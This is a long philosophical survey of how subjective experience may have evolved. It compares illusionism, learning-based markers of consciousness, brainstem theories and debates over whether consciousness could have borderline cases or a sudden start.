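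This answer removes the contradiction, because someone can believe that they have a quality without having it, but the view is still hard to believe. A toothache seems to be more than a strong belief about a tooth. Under a dentist's anaesthetic, you can believe that your tooth is badly damaged without it hurting, and the change when the anaesthetic wears off is not obviously another belief. The illusionist would point to everything else that changes, such as your attention, mood and desire for a painkiller. Chalmers and Dennett's original disagreement is about whether these changes add up to the hurt.

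Illusionists must also explain how the illusion arises. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) admits that they can so far offer only vague sketches, which critics easily dismiss. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) suggests that researchers ask what happens next when something reaches consciousness, and keep asking until they have explained all its effects, including our convictions about it. They can do this whichever view of experience is right. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that if everything is physical, experience must be an illusion, and that no intermediate position is tenable. But he denies that everything is physical, partly because he thinks physicalism would leave our judgements about consciousness without any rational basis.

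Illusionism also has an odd consequence for animals. A mouse presumably has no beliefs about the nature of its own pain, so it may not be subject to the illusion. The illusionist can say that the mouse still suffers, because it is distressed and struggles to escape. The illusion may then be limited to creatures that can think about their own minds, and explaining it would fall to those who study humans and perhaps a few other species. The hard problem would apply to all feeling animals, as Chalmers thinks, but only humans would be confused in the way that leads them to raise it.

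### What each view takes for granted

| View | What it takes as basic | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic dualism (Chalmers) | Physical properties, experience, and laws that connect them | Why those laws hold |
| Panpsychism (Strawson) | Matter that already involves simple experience | How small experiences make up one subject |
| Panprotopsychism (which Nagel's argument allows) | Matter with unknown properties that can give rise to experience | What those properties are |
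| Two kinds of explanation (Maxwell) | Brain processes with both a physical and an experiential side | Why a given process has a given feel, which Maxwell thinks nothing could explain |
| Identity theory (Papineau, Loar) | Physical processes, some of which are experiences | Why these processes, and not others, are experiences |
| Illusionism (Frankish, Dennett) | Physical processes that produce beliefs about experience | How they produce such a powerful illusion |

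Identity theorists and illusionists can follow the methodological claim completely, since they begin with processes that involve no experience. Chalmers and Strawson can't follow it when they explain experience, because their starting points already include experience. They can still follow it for reasoning and language, and neither makes an exception for humans. Chalmers's laws would apply to any animal with the right kind of brain, and Strawson's particles are the same in a mouse as in a person.

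## Which evolved abilities might have brought experience with them?

Chalmers thinks laws of nature link experience to certain physical processes, while identity theorists think experience is one of those processes. On either view, we still have to find out which processes they are and which animals have them. Researchers who study the origin of experience usually pick an ability that some animals have and others lack, and argue that experience came with it. The abilities in the four proposals below differ, but none requires language or human reasoning.

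### Learning with no fixed limit

A sea slug can learn to pull in its gill at a light touch if the touch has come with an electric shock. Many simple animals learn to connect two events in this way. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, proposed that experience came with a more open-ended kind of learning, which they call *unlimited associative learning*. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, describe five features that distinguish it. A bee might learn, for example, that a blue flower with a white centre and a smell of mint holds nectar.

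- The bee learns about this combination, not just about blue.
- It can do so even if the combination is new to it and triggers no inborn response.
- It can build further learning on the result. If it always passes a certain stump on the way to the flower, the stump becomes attractive too (*second-order conditioning*).
- It can connect events with a gap between them, such as a scent that fades before the bee drinks (*trace conditioning*).
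- It can quickly revise what things are worth. If the flower dries up, the bee loses interest.

Such learning has limits in principle, but no animal could reach them. If a bee could detect 40 features, each present or absent, there would be about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible combinations. A bee that lived for six weeks and met a new combination every second would meet about 3.6 million of them.

Birch and colleagues borrow their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most accept that anything with a boundary, a metabolism, growth, reproduction and a few other capacities is alive. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single sign that all of these were present, and proposed the ability to pass on an unlimited variety of features to offspring. Birch and colleagues similarly list eight capacities that they think are together enough for experience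 in a living thing, and argue that an animal needs all eight to learn as the bee does.

| Capacity | What the bee needs it for |
|---|---|
| Sharing information between systems | Combining sight, smell and memory |
| Binding features together | Perceiving one blue, minty flower |
| Selective attention | Picking the flower out from the leaves |
| Representing the world and the body | Storing something that stands for the flower |
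| Integrating information over time | Linking the stump to what comes later |
| Evaluating things | Treating nectar as good |
| Agency and a body | Choosing a movement and making it |
| Distinguishing self from other | Telling a swaying flower from a view that shifts because the bee turned |

The five features of the learning itself should also occur together, because they use some of the same mechanisms. An animal often sees only part of a flower and has to complete the pattern from memory. Learning to value the part because of the value of the whole is already a form of second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns, the animal has to keep one in mind while it examines the other, and this ability also helps it to link events separated in time. Birch and colleagues therefore predict that a brain injury that impairs one of these abilities will impair the others to some extent.

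They think that most vertebrates can learn in this way, as can octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. The evidence is piecemeal, since researchers have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about new combinations in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. Sea slugs, earthworms and their relatives, and nematode worms probably lack the full set of abilities, though few of their species have been tested thoroughly. If this is right, experience arose at least three times, and in vertebrates no later than the Cambrian, the period that began about 540 million years ago and in which most major groups of animals appeared.

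The main test involves people because only they can tell us what they experienced. Experimenters can flash a picture and cover it so quickly with another pattern that nobody reports seeing it. Birch and colleagues predict that people may still learn simple associations with the hidden picture, but won't be able to do trace conditioning, build second-order associations on a new combination, or quickly revise its value.

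A 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire gives this some support. Volunteers repeatedly heard a tone and then felt a puff of air in the eye, to test whether they would learn to blink at the tone. In one version the tone continued until the puff, and in the other a silence of half a second or a full second separated them. Without a gap, people learned equally well whether or not they had noticed how the tone and the puff were related. With a gap, only those who had noticed learned. Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, learned at the normal rate without a gap but failed to learn with one.

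This evidence is weaker than it first appears. All the volunteers heard the tone, but some missed its relation to the puff, so the result links trace conditioning to *knowing about* a connection, not to experiencing a sound. The patients presumably heard the tone too, so experiencing something is not enough for this kind of learning. Birch and colleagues could answer that the tone was available to the right mechanisms and only the patients' memory failed. The clearest way to refute their prediction would be to find people who learn in the unlimited way from things they never experience.

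In one of five experiments that Ryan Scott and colleagues reported in 2018, people heard names too faintly to notice them and saw the names of professions too briefly to notice those. Later, a name slowed people down when they classified the profession that had accompanied it, so they had apparently linked a sound to a sight without experiencing either. This casts doubt on the idea that combining information from different senses requires experience, though it doesn't show second-order conditioning or learning about value. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* likewise notes that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they don't consciously perceive.

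Some philosophers also reject the list of eight capacities. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state, and the bee could have every capacity in the table without doing so. Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that such self-representation is necessary. But supporters of higher-order theories still don't accept the list, which Birch and colleagues presented as one that researchers already agree on.

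### Maps and rewards

Todd Feinberg, a psychiatrist, and Jon Mallatt, a biologist, look for two abilities. The first is forming detailed images of the world or the body. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain, so the brain contains a map of the scene, and it has similar maps for touch and pitch. The second is learning complex new behaviour from rewards and punishments, which they take as a sign of good and bad feelings.

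In *Unlocking the "Mystery" of Consciousness*, published in Scientific American, Feinberg and Mallatt explain that these abilities depend on features that complex brains add to the general functions of life. These features are better eyes, ears and noses, more levels of processing, more communication between those levels, and more memory. They found that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) passed both of their tests, and that all three groups have these features, although their brains evolved separately. They date the first vertebrates and arthropods with experience to between 540 and 520 million years ago, when animals began to hunt one another and needed good senses to survive.

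Ginsburg and Jablonka arrived at nearly the same list of animals, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because both pairs look for flexible learning. Feinberg and Mallatt also assume that maps in the brain give rise to mental images. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains maps of the body too, yet people born without one still have experiences. Feinberg and Mallatt can answer that no single feature is enough and experience needs the whole set. But then we need a reason to think the whole set is enough. The animals that pass the tests can't provide one, because nobody has an independent way to check whether a crab, for example, feels anything.

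Feinberg and Mallatt also try to explain why the connection between brain and feeling seems so mysterious. We can't observe what produces our experiences because we have no sense organ directed at our own nerve cells, and we can't have somebody else's experiences because no nerves connect one brain to another. Both points are true, but we also can't sense the chemistry of our own livers or share someone else's, and that doesn't make livers mysterious. The missing connections explain why we can't watch our own pain arise in the brain, but they don't explain why there is any pain.

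### The view from the midbrain

Most neuroscientists think that experience arises in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) argued that it arises instead in the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain and evolved far earlier. To decide what to do next, a moving animal has to combine information about where things are, which actions are possible, and what it needs. Merker thinks that the upper brainstem does this, and that this process is basic experience.

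Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended the idea to insects in 2016. When you move your eyes, the image on your retina shifts, but the world seems to stay still because your brain allows for the movement. If you gently push the side of one eye with a finger, the world seems to jump. Barron and Klein argue that the midbrain allows for an animal's movements by modelling its moving body in its surroundings, which gives the animal a point of view, and that parts of the insect brain do the same. A hungry ant can head for a place where it found food yesterday, whereas a hungry nematode just moves around more. They therefore attribute experience to vertebrates and insects but not nematodes, and trace its origin to the Cambrian.

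Children with a rare condition called hydranencephaly are born without most of the cortex. Doctors often classify them as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. In 2004, Merker spent a week with five of these children and their families, and saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and respond to familiar people. This is moving evidence, but some of these children have remnants of cortex, and a smile doesn't prove there is a feeling behind it.

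Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, describe two systems in the brainstem. A network of cells keeps the rest of the brain awake, and a small region called the *periaqueductal gray* makes being awake pleasant or unpleasant. Extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray on both sides removes nearly all outward signs of consciousness in several mammals, while more limited damage can leave an animal awake with a blank stare. Sal-Sarria and colleagues add that these structures mature early, so a fetus might have simple feelings in the last third of pregnancy. However, an animal that can no longer express feelings may still have them, so neither the loss of outward signs nor the blank stare shows that feeling is gone.

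Marshall Devor and Mark Baron base their case on pain. Dolan (2026) explains in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* that electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see lights or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. A patient with extensive damage to the brain areas that most researchers associate with pain could still feel it fully. Devor's laboratory made rats as unresponsive as under general anaesthesia by injecting tiny amounts of anaesthetic into one part of their brainstems (Starr, 2026, *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*). *Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (2025) proposes that raw consciousness began with pain and that the cortex contributed only much later. *Might pain be experienced in the brainstem* (2022) suggests that the cortex then expanded to feed better information to a system that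 already had experiences.

The rat experiments don't settle the matter, because defenders of the cortex already accept that consciousness depends on the brainstem. They compare the brainstem to a television's power supply. Cutting the power turns off the picture, but that doesn't show that the power supply produces the picture.

People with *blindsight* provide evidence on the other side. They have lost part of the visual cortex and say they see nothing in the matching part of their field of view, although signals from their eyes still reach the midbrain. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked a man known as GY to say whether a pattern had appeared in his blind area, and then to bet a small or a large sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but he placed the large bet on only about half of his correct answers. At even odds,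 someone who is right 70% of the time wins more on average with the larger bet, so GY should have chosen it every time if he had known how well he was doing. He seems to have used the information without being aware of it, although a cautious man with a faint impression might also have bet small.

Visual signals can reach the midbrain and guide a choice without any experience that the person can report. Supporters of Merker's view can reply that losing part of the cortex also disturbs the midbrain. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and they stopped responding to anything on the opposite side. When he then damaged the midbrain on the side where the cortex was intact, they began to respond again. The first operation had apparently upset a balance between the two halves of the midbrain rather than destroying the cats' only means of locating things.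 The recovery shows that losing cortex can suppress what the midbrain does, but it doesn't show that the recovered cats had visual experiences.

Stimulating structures below the cortex can also produce feelings. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, some patients with Parkinson's disease laughed when doctors stimulated a structure deep in the brain, and said they really felt amused. Others cried without feeling sad. But the activity may have spread upwards and caused the feeling in the cortex, a reply that Cottier (2026) reports in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* and Matthias Michel defends. Focused ultrasound may soon let researchers stimulate deep structures without surgery. Michel says he "would be blown away", and could change his mind, if this restored the sensation of pain to someone who had lost it through damage to the cortex. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist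 who still leans towards a cortical explanation, thinks there isn't yet enough evidence for either side.

### A body with something to lose

Like Lyon's biogenic approach, the last group of theories starts with what every living thing must do to stay alive. Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) says the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio was among the first to publish research, in the early 1990s, suggesting that feelings such as hunger and pain are the foundation of consciousness. Veit's proposal that pleasant and unpleasant feelings came first also belongs in this group. Whether an animal does best to feed, hide, grow or breed depends on its age, reserves and surroundings. Veit argues that when bodies and lives became more complicated in the Cambrian, animals needed a common scale for comparing these options, and that feeling good or bad provided one.

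Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, traces the same problem back to the first cells. A starving cell could digest its own membrane, which is nutritious and close at hand, but it could not then use the next meal. Selection favoured cells that burned their reserves first and broke down only damaged parts. Stibel calls this *proto-control* and does not regard it as conscious. As bodies acquired more systems, those systems began to compete, and animals evolved ways to decide between them. Experience came with what he calls *settlement*, in which an animal whose survival is at stake resolves a conflict between very different needs quickly enough to act.

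Suppose a hungry squirrel sees nuts in the open and a shape that might be a hawk. If eating would add 3 percentage points to its chance of surviving the week and going into the open would subtract 5, it should stay where it is. If it were so hungry that eating would add 20 points, it should go. A squirrel doesn't calculate percentages, but it has to compare hunger with fear somehow, and Stibel thinks feelings let it do so. Its attention, heartbeat, muscles and memory then adjust to the decision.

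Stibel thinks primates are conscious to a high degree and leaves open whether insects and octopuses are conscious. He doesn't list which animals are conscious or tie settlement to a particular period. He also argues that today's large AI models are not conscious, however capable they are, because they have no body to maintain and nothing of their own to lose.

To test his theory, he suggests making animals choose between food and danger, then checking whether harder conflicts slow them down and raise their arousal, and whether they can apply what they learn from one conflict to another. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues had already tested something similar in 2022. They let bumblebees choose between cool feeders and feeders heated to a harmful 55 °C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when both kinds held equally sweet sugar water, but used the hot ones more as the cool ones became less sweet.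 They relied on colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so they must have made the comparison in the brain and not just through a reflex.

But nematodes, which have 302 nerve cells, make similar trade-offs. Hungry ones are more likely to cross a harmful barrier to reach the smell of food. Either these worms have feelings, or an animal can weigh food against danger without feelings. Stibel can reply that the worms may be unable to apply a lesson from one conflict to another, as the rest of his test requires. That would separate worms from bees by how flexibly they make decisions, but we would still have to show that flexible decisions involve feeling and simple ones don't.

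### Naming a function "experience"

All four proposals face the same objection. In each, a useful ability, such as learning about new flowers, mapping a scene, tracking one's own movements or comparing hunger with fear, either is experience or brings experience with it. But the calculation that keeps the squirrel in place would give the same result whether or not the squirrel felt afraid. This is Chalmers's hard problem, which a better description of the function doesn't solve.

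Stibel confronts the problem most directly. He argues that a settlement has to be the animal's own to guide its behaviour, and that the feeling is simply this process from the inside. He says a creature that behaved the same way without a point of view would only mimic settlement, just as a computer simulation of flight produces no lift. But this makes a point of view part of what "settlement" means. Settlement then requires experience by definition, so we can no longer infer from the squirrel's behaviour, or even its brain activity, that it has settlement. Stibel accepts that no experiment can establish that a system is conscious, and he doesn't claim to derive feelings from physics.

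Birch and colleagues more modestly propose unlimited associative learning as a *marker* of experience. A marker can be reliable before anyone understands why. Doctors used sweet urine as a sign of diabetes for centuries before anyone discovered insulin. If people could never learn this way from things they don't experience, we would have a reason to link such learning to experience, even with the hard problem unsolved.

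This is a fair reply, but it is strongest for humans. Doctors could compare the urine with the illness in every new patient because they could see the illness by other means. We can make that comparison for experience only in creatures that tell us what they feel. Suppose one theory holds that this kind of learning comes with experience in every animal, and a rival holds that it does so only in animals with a cortex. Humans have both the learning and a cortex, so a given result in humans is equally likely under either theory and doesn't change the odds between them.

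Experiments on other species can provide slightly better evidence. In 2021 Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues showed people a cue on one side of a screen, followed by a target on the other. People who saw the cue learned to look away from it and found the target faster. When the cue was too brief for them to notice, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. Rhesus monkeys showed the same reversal. Birch and colleagues predict that bees will similarly lose the more advanced kinds of learning, but not the simpler ones, when experimenters hide a stimulus in the way that makes people unaware of it. If they did, bees would share a pattern that in people depends on whether they experience the stimulus. That would be evidence that bees have experiences, though they could still have two ways of processing a signal and feel nothing in either.

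Evidence of this strength may be enough for some practical purposes. In the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, nearly 600 signatories said there is at least a realistic possibility of experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. One can accept that without knowing which of the four proposals is right.

### Could a single cell feel?

None of these tests excludes simpler creatures, because a marker can show that a creature has experience, but its absence doesn't show that experience is missing. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that some researchers attribute sentience even to single cells. The psychologist Arthur Reber, for example, thinks that sentience began with the first cells. Cells sense their surroundings, keep traces of the past, and approach some things and avoid others. If experience is tied to staying alive, it may seem arbitrary to say that it began with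 animals. Supporters of such views also point out that ether stops a Venus flytrap from closing, much as it makes a patient unresponsive.

But ether acts on membranes and their channels, which flytraps and people both have. It can stop a plant's electrical signals whether or not they come with feeling. The other evidence is about what cells do, and we can describe how a bacterium follows a trail of sugar, as Stibel does, without supposing that it likes sugar. Birch and colleagues invite anyone who believes that cells feel to propose a marker that a cell could have, and to show that the marker requires capacities sufficient for experience. Showing this would be difficult, because a cell has few of the capacities on their list.

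General anaesthesia also counts against the argument from staying alive. Almost every cell in an anaesthetised patient's brain keeps repairing itself, taking in sugar and maintaining its membrane, yet the patient feels nothing. So the patient needs more than self-maintaining cells to have experiences. A defender can say that each cell still has its own tiny experience, separate from the patient's. But nothing the patient could report would count for or against that claim, and the defender, like panpsychists, would also have to explain how billions of small experiences could become one when the patient wakes up.

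## Did experience begin gradually or all at once?

The ability that brought experience with it, whichever it was, probably evolved slowly. One species can learn slightly more flexibly than another, or form slightly more detailed maps in its brain. It is much harder to see how a creature could be slightly closer to feeling something while still feeling nothing. Three plausible statements show the difficulty.

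1. The bodily basis of experience changed by small steps, with no sharp line anywhere.
2. At any given moment, a creature either has some experience or has none.
3. Experience depends on its bodily basis so closely that it has a sharp line only if the basis has one.

A mouse that feels pain could descend, through an unbroken line of mothers and daughters, from a simple sea creature that felt nothing 600 million years ago. At one generation a year, the line contains about 600 million animals. If the second statement is true, one of them was the first to feel anything, and her mother never did. But the two differed by only a few mutations, like any other mother and daughter in the line. If the first statement is true, there is no sharp boundary between their bodies, and if the third is also true, there is none between their experiences either. The three statements therefore can't all be true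 if the line starts without experience and ends with it.

Most features don't raise this problem. The mouse has a long tail and the sea creature had none, but nobody expects to find the first animal with a long tail, because "long" has no exact lower limit.

Schwitzgebel (2009) pointed out that even if we treat humans as the exception, we still have to say which of our ancestors, from australopithecines to *Homo erectus* and early *Homo sapiens*, had experience. Yet he could not make sense of a gradual beginning, which would require creatures that neither quite have experience nor quite lack it. He could picture a man who is borderline bald, but not a creature that is borderline conscious.

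### Richer experience and the first experience

According to research that Velmans (2007) describes in *The Co-Evolution of Matter and Consciousness*, a frog's eye responds to only four things: lasting contrasts in brightness, moving edges, small moving spots and a general dimming. If frogs have visual experience, it is presumably much poorer than ours. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that experience grew richer gradually, but this doesn't explain how the first experience arose.

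Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen compare having a subjective point of view with belonging to the United Nations. Some member states are far richer than others, but none is more of a member than another. Similarly, a mildly sedated person may be conscious of less than someone who is fully awake but still be just as conscious.

Velmans divides theories of the origin of experience into *discontinuity theories*, which hold that experience appeared at some stage in the evolution of matter, and *continuity theories*, which hold that some primitive form of it accompanied matter from the start. This is a different question from whether human and animal minds differ only in degree. A discontinuity theorist can accept a blurred start by giving up the second statement, or a sharp start by giving up the first or the third. A continuity theorist can keep all three, because on that view the line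 of ancestors never lacked experience.

### The case against a blurred start

Michael Antony argues in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) that our concept of a conscious state has no borderline cases. As Schwitzgebel explains in *Borderline consciousness* (2023), we conceive of borderline baldness by imagining a series of men with less and less hair, but Antony can find nothing to play the part of hair in a series from no experience to experience. A point of view can't play that part, because having one already implies experience. Brain activity varies by degrees, but our concept of experience doesn't specify which brain activity experience requires, so materialists and dualists can share the concept. Antony had already argued in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if the concept is sharp, and correctly so, common versions of the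 identity theory are false.

Jonathan Simon thinks Antony's conditions are faulty and offers a different argument in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2016). He starts with an ordinary borderline case. If we learn that a man in a roomful of ordinary-sized European men is 5 feet 10 inches, we can see why he is a borderline case of "tall". Simon holds that every borderline case has a description that shows why it is borderline, as the man's height does here. Just calling him "borderline tall" wouldn't count as such a description.

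Even with a description of a worm's body down to the last molecule, we can still conceive of a creature that fits it and definitely feels nothing, like the unfeeling mouse, so the description doesn't show that the worm is a borderline case. Descriptions of feelings don't establish borderline cases either. A volunteer who listens to fainter and fainter tones may reach a point where she can't tell whether she heard one, but there could still have been a last tone that she heard. Simon concludes that experience has no borderline cases. His argument assumes only that zombies are conceivable, which many materialists accept. It doesn't require Chalmers's further claim that they are possible.

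Simon's argument depends heavily on his claim about descriptions. No description of a mouse's brain shows that the mouse *definitely* feels pain either, yet we don't conclude that it feels none. Simon treats borderline cases differently because he thinks competent speakers can, in principle, detect vagueness. But experience might lack a sharp line for reasons nobody could discover just by understanding the word "experience". Simon leaves open that experience could be indeterminate without being vague in his sense. He also allows that there may be borderline cases if matter has an inner nature we don't yet have the concepts to describe.

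### Neither feeling nor unfeeling

McGinn writes in *Consciousness and Evolution* that if evolution was gradual, there must have been an intermediate stage, though he wonders whether "semi-conscious mind" is a contradiction. Schwitzgebel now defends the idea of borderline consciousness, which he couldn't picture in 2009. He thinks we fail to imagine a borderline case because we try to imagine what it would be like. But a state that is definitely like something isn't borderline. A groggy feeling on waking doesn't count, because it is definitely a feeling. Schwitzgebel compares demanding to know what a borderline case is like with refusing to accept that a shade is borderline green until it matches a sample of definite green.

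We could describe borderline cases from the outside if we had the right theory. According to *global workspace* theories, we experience whatever information the brain makes widely available to memory, speech, planning and other processes. When experimenters show a picture briefly and then cover it with another pattern, people ordinarily see the picture if it was shown for 200 milliseconds, but not if it was shown for 30. At some duration in between, a person might be able to report the picture when asked one question but not another. If experiencing something consists in its being available for report, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the person experienced the picture. Schwitzgebel also suggests land snails, fetuses and people falling asleep as possible borderline cases.

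One could object that definite experiences all seem equally definite, whereas some bald men are closer than others to being borderline cases. Schwitzgebel replies that some things are borderline vehicles, such as a piece of cardboard that a child uses as a sled, even though a bus and a bicycle are both simply vehicles and neither seems closer to the borderline.

These replies show that borderline experience isn't obviously contradictory. The positive reason to believe in it is that most natural theories tie experience to something that comes in degrees, such as flexible learning or information sharing in the brain. Schwitzgebel admits that someone certain that borderline cases are impossible could reject those theories instead.

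In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021) suggests that our experience may be a combination of several features with separate histories, so no single property had to come into existence gradually. He compares experience with life. Viruses have some features of living things but lack others, so biologists can describe them fully without deciding whether they are "really" alive.

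Single cells already sense their surroundings and respond. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets with different roles. Animals with a left and a right side developed patterns of activity that span the brain, so that a sight and a touch can both affect what the animal is already doing. They also began to allow for the effects of their own movements on their senses, which let them distinguish themselves from the world. A creature might have some of these features and lack others. Godfrey-Smith would not give it a score for experience, just as biologists don't look for the second most complex organism. A mother and daughter in our line could then differ slightly in one feature, and there would be no answer to which of them felt something first.

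Godfrey-Smith describes this history as a sketch of how experience might have arisen, and it depends on uncertain claims about early nervous systems. His comparison with life works only if experience consists of such features, which Chalmers denies. Godfrey-Smith finds it hard not to think of an animal with all of them as something like an experiencing being, but he grants that this intuition doesn't count for much.

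### A sudden start

Velmans asks discontinuity theorists, who believe experience began suddenly, "What switched the lights on?" The most promising answer is a physical threshold. If brains crossed one, as cooling water does when it freezes, the first statement is false and experience could have started suddenly for a natural reason. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this would avoid dualism. Schwitzgebel also allows that the brain may typically change abruptly when a person becomes conscious of something.

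But a change can be abrupt without being perfectly sharp. Ice takes time to form, and for a moment the water is not quite liquid or solid. In a random network of finite size, no single link marks the point where the huge cluster appears, and at 1.01 links per point, just above the threshold, the biggest cluster holds only about 2% of the points. If a creature can't be a borderline case even for a thousandth of a second, thresholds like these aren't sharp enough.

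Schwitzgebel raises a further difficulty for the view that experience began all at once. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. If experience began with a similar jump, we might expect memory, attention and behaviour to change suddenly too, but animals' abilities form something close to a continuum. If experience jumped while everything else barely changed, it would seem to have almost no effect on what animals do.

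The first experience might instead have been tiny but definite, as a penny is a tiny but definite amount of money. Schwitzgebel calls this the *Luminous Penny View*. Such an experience might be like a visual field shrunk to a single grey dot. He objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard has good eyes, so if it consciously sees anything, it presumably sees more than a dot. Ants and snails can also sense a good deal, so we would have to look at ever simpler things until we were close to panpsychism.

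This objection assumes that an animal's experience roughly matches what it can sense. But GY, the man with blindsight, could use visual information that he seemed not to experience. An early animal might have had good eyes, no visual experience, and one faint feeling of discomfort. We have no evidence that such an animal existed, but the lizard's good eyes don't rule it out.

Chalmers could give up the third statement instead. If basic laws connect experience to physical processes, one of them might set an exact threshold for experience, and a daughter whose brain just passed it would have experiences while her mother had none. Godfrey-Smith says that it seems dualistic for experience to appear suddenly while biology changes smoothly, but Chalmers is a dualist and would hardly count that as an objection. A bigger problem is that such a law would have to refer to an exact quantity, and "widely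 available in the brain" doesn't specify one.

### Something that was always there

Michael Tye used to think that experience could have borderline cases. In *Vagueness and the evolution of consciousness*, Tye (2021) argues that both sudden and gradual accounts of its origin face problems, and that a basic kind of consciousness was always here. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, explains that on Tye's view this basic consciousness has no content and belongs to every elementary particle. When particles make up a brain state that represents something and is ready to guide action, the consciousness transfers to that state. What the experience is like depends on what the state represents. Rocks have no such states, so they feel nothing, even though their particles are conscious. Tye compares this with a play, which may not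 be elegant as a whole even if every act is.

This allows the content of experience to change gradually, while the basic ingredient never has to come into existence. But the reviewer objects that readiness to guide action comes in degrees. Some ancestor had a state that was only just ready to guide action, and we would have to ask whether consciousness had transferred to it, which raises the original puzzle again. Schwitzgebel raises a similar problem for other panpsychists. Unless every collection of particles has its own experience, they must say which collections do and whether the line is sharp.

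Velmans prefers a continuity theory because he finds every proposed starting point arbitrary. He thinks discontinuity theorists confuse the conditions for experience to exist with the conditions for it to take a particular form. This is a good objection to theories that tie all experience to language. We need language for verbal thoughts, but if we also needed it for pain, babies would feel none. The objection gives less support to the claim that matter without a nervous system has experience.

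Velmans also quotes the biologist Thomas Huxley, who wrote in 1874 that complex natural phenomena don't appear suddenly, without simpler ones before them. Huxley was arguing that consciousness did not begin with humans. His principle is a reason to expect simpler experiences before ours, but it doesn't imply that the first atoms had experience.

### What gradual evolution supports

Bodies evolved gradually by natural causes, but it follows that experience did too only if experience can have borderline cases. If it can, Schwitzgebel and Godfrey-Smith can describe the whole line of ancestors without assuming any experience at the start. If it can't, gradual evolution is a problem for most natural explanations, because they tie experience to processes with no sharp limits. Simon presents this problem as a challenge to materialism, while Tye uses it to argue for consciousness in matter itself.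 Whether experience can have borderline cases is still disputed. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) calls vagueness at the boundaries of consciousness a plausible but controversial assumption.

A gradual start to experience would not solve the hard problem, but gradual evolution does count against the idea that experience began with humans. A sharp line between the first humans and their ancestors would separate a mother and daughter with nearly identical brains. A line anywhere else in our ancestry would do the same, so even people who believe in a sudden start would need some other reason to place it at the first humans.
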